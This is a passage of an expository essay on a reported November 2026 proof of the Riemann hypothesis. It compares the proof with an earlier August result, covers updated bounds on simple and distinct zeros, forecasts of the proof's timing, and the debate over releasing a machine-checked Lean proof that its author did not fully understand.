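where n runs over the prime powers up to y and γ is here Euler's constant, about 0.577. The sum counts prime powers with weights, and the other terms subtract the smooth estimate. What remains is a constant, log 2π, plus one wave for each zero. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the waves never add up to more than about 0.046 × √y. At y = 10, for example, G is 1.861 and log 2π is 1.838, so the waves contribute 0.023, well below the limit of 0.146.

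The hard part of the proof is an upper bound on a combination of such sums. For any small ε, there are arbitrarily large values of Y for which the combination stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2). The wave from a zero with real part 0.7, for example, would exceed this bound. So no zero can lie to the right of the critical line, and by the functional equation none can lie to the left.

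The November bound differs from the August proof mainly because it holds at every point, without exception, while the August proof relied on averages.

None of these accounts mentions the rank–trace inequality, the matrix of shifted windows or pair correlation. The timeline in the announcement starts on 6 October, with a determinant that Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. One entry seems to concern the sign of Weil's form, which the August proof also uses, but number theorists had worked with that form for decades. The two proofs are more clearly linked through people, since Alpöge had checked the August proof and he thanks both Sumner and Furman. On this evidence, the November proof used no idea from the August one, though a readable account could still reveal a smaller influence.

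### What became of the August figures?

Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Several are about simple and distinct zeros. The table compares the August bounds with the best current bounds.

| | August proof | After the November proof |
|---|---|---|
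| Zeros of ζ on the line | 67.25% | 100% |
| Simple zeros of ζ | 67.25% | 71.27% |
| Distinct zeros of ζ | 83.62% | 85.37% |
| Zeros of a single Dirichlet L-function on the line | 67.25% | 100% |
| Simple zeros, average over Dirichlet L-functions | 81.1% | 93.5% |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis immediately made the August figure for simple zeros of ζ out of date. In *On simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function*, Bui and Heath-Brown (2013) had shown that at least 19/27 of the zeros, or 70.4%, are simple under the Riemann hypothesis. An earlier proof by Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek had also assumed the generalised Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits the size of Dirichlet L-functions on the critical line. Bui and Heath-Brown removed that assumption, but the November archive would have proved it anyway, because its result for Dirichlet L-functions implies it.

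Their method relies on the derivative ζ′, which is 0 at every multiple zero of ζ. Multiply ζ′ by a mollifier, rescale, and call the result F. Only the simple zeros contribute to the average of F over all zeros, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

proportion of simple zeros ≥ (average of F)² / (average of |F|²)

With the best mollifier, the average of F tends to 19/24 and the average of |F|² tends to 57/64. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives 19/27.

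By the end of November, Xu (2026), in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function*, had raised this to 71.27% by adding a second test at each zero. Take a zero of multiplicity m, and add up Montgomery's weight w over its distances to all the zeros, including itself. The zero itself contributes m, and when every zero is on the line the others contribute 0 or more. The explicit formula turns the total into 1 − 2J, where J is the real part of a sum over prime powers up to nearly T. Hence, up to a small error,

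m ≤ 1 − 2J

At a multiple zero, m is at least 2, so J + 1/2 is at most 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument therefore works with J + 1/2 in place of F. The average of J + 1/2 is 1/3 and the average of its square is at most 1/6, so the proportion of simple zeros is at least (1/9)/(1/6) = 2/3, which is Montgomery's bound from 1973.

The two tests use different information, and the best combination in this simplest form gives 70.54%. Better weights and mollifiers raise this to 70.74%, which Xu shows is the most that averages and averages of squares can give. The rest of the gain comes from fourth powers and products of several primes.

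The inequality for m requires every nontrivial zero to be on the critical line. The November proof showed that this holds for ζ, so number theorists can use Montgomery's non-negative terms again.

Under the Riemann hypothesis, the bound for distinct zeros rose from 85.08%, in Alpöge and Furman's August paper, to 85.37%, an improvement of about 0.3 of a percentage point. Xu gives the previous best bound as 84.77%, which makes the improvement look twice as large.

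The proof also made the bounds in the autumn papers on the August method redundant. Cobeli and Zaharescu had proved that at least 8/9 of the zeros are simple or on the line, and that proportion is now known to be 100%. Lamzouri had shown that the proportion of simple zeros and the proportion on the line average at least 83.62%. With 100% of zeros on the line, this implies only that at least 67.25% are simple, which is the August bound.

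For a single Dirichlet L-function, it is less clear what proportion of zeros can be proved simple. The bounds of 19/27 and 71.27% are theorems about ζ. Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat derived a bound of 67.92% for ζ from pair totals, which should carry over because the pair totals are the same. That is barely above the August figure, so the August constant is still close to the best available here.

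Averages over many Dirichlet L-functions have risen much further. Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat had obtained 93.50% for simple zeros by assuming the generalised hypothesis, which the archive proves. Xu raises this to 93.51% and obtains 96.75% for distinct zeros. These averages weight the functions differently from the August average of 81.1%, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

Some consequences go beyond Dirichlet L-functions. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) is about the density hypothesis, which limits how many zeros can lie to the right of a given vertical line. This had been proved for a large class of related series, but only for real parts above 9/10. The November proof extends the range to all real parts above 3/4, even though the Riemann hypothesis for ζ does not directly restrict where the zeros of those series lie.

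### Did the August predictions hold?

Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect its techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard told Scientific American that approaches of this kind offered no pathway to one. Both statements were about methods, and both remain correct.

The November proof gives only limited support to the view that the August techniques could never have proved the Riemann hypothesis, because it shows only that another method worked. The better reason for that view, already available in August, is that those techniques rely on averages.

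In those remarks, Anthropic and Maynard said only that these methods would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but many people also believed that no proof would come soon. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and still expected one in about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

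Claude also forecast badly. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", when the proof already existed or was about to appear.

Judging that a known method will fail tells an expert little about methods nobody has thought of yet. Alpöge's timeline begins eight weeks after the August announcement and spans 41 days, so Maynard could not have assessed that work in August. The better guide to timing was Anthropic's closing remark that Claude, like many people, underestimates how fast AI is improving.

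### A short proof and a very long one

The August proof establishes a weaker result than the November proof, but it is much better understood. In the 10 August version of Claude (2026), the argument from the linear algebra to the main theorems takes about eleven pages, and a graduate student in number theory could follow most of it. Lamzouri published a simpler proof within 30 days. Others found the method's limits, and Ye showed that two papers from 2000 contained most of what the method needed.

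Nobody could do this with the November proof at first, because only the code was available to read. One of the checkers that Sutherland ran accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, but understanding the proof takes much longer. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

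On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. According to Rubinstein, six checkers accepted the compact edition.

Rubinstein has also written a guide with the help of three AI systems. It had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to an inequality for a sum over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements. It doesn't fully prove any of them, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear about the proof.

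The mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad formerly supervised Alessandro Masullo, whose own 940-page draft proof appeared on the same day and is, by Masullo's account, far from ready. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He thinks the existence of a proof and its author's understanding of it are now separate, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away.

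Conrad's objection does not make the theorem less certain, since the checkers do not depend on what Alpöge understands. It is stronger as a complaint about what readers received. In August, Alpöge and Furman had worked through the argument before the announcement, so others could simplify and criticise the proof from the first day. But keeping the November proof private would only have delayed the same work. Persiflage ends his post with the remark that "the work on RH can begin". Within five days of the proof's release, other people had checked it, begun a guide to it and shortened it, which seems a good enough reason to have published it.

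For now, the August theorem and its small improvements are the strongest results on the proportion of zeros on the line whose proofs people can follow from beginning to end.

### What is the August method still good for?

The August proof no longer adds anything to what is known about which zeros of ζ or of Dirichlet L-functions are on the line. Its remaining use is for functions whose own version of the Riemann hypothesis is unproved. Ye notes that Murty and Zaharescu studied pair correlation for the whole Selberg class, a broad class of functions that have an Euler product and a functional equation. The L-functions of elliptic curves, for example, are expected to fit such a theory as ζ does, and the November archive does not cover them.

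The method weakens quickly there, however. The L-function of an elliptic curve has about twice as many zeros up to a given height as ζ, while the products of waves still cancel only for prime powers up to about T. The window is then only half as long as it should be for that many zeros. Putting λ = 1/2 into Alpöge and Furman's formula for shorter windows gives

2 − 1/λ − λ/3 = 2 − 2 − 1/6 = −1/6

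The lower bound is negative, and therefore useless, even with the cosine window. The method should still show that at least 6/13 of the zeros, or 46%, are distinct, which follows by Cauchy–Schwarz because the sum of squares is 13/6 per zero in this case. To prove anything about the critical line, the method would need prime powers beyond T, which is the same obstacle as for ζ.

If Alpöge's proof extends to these L-functions, as he expects, this use will shrink too. The rank–trace inequality and Lamzouri's version of it will remain valid, since neither depends on any property of zeta functions.
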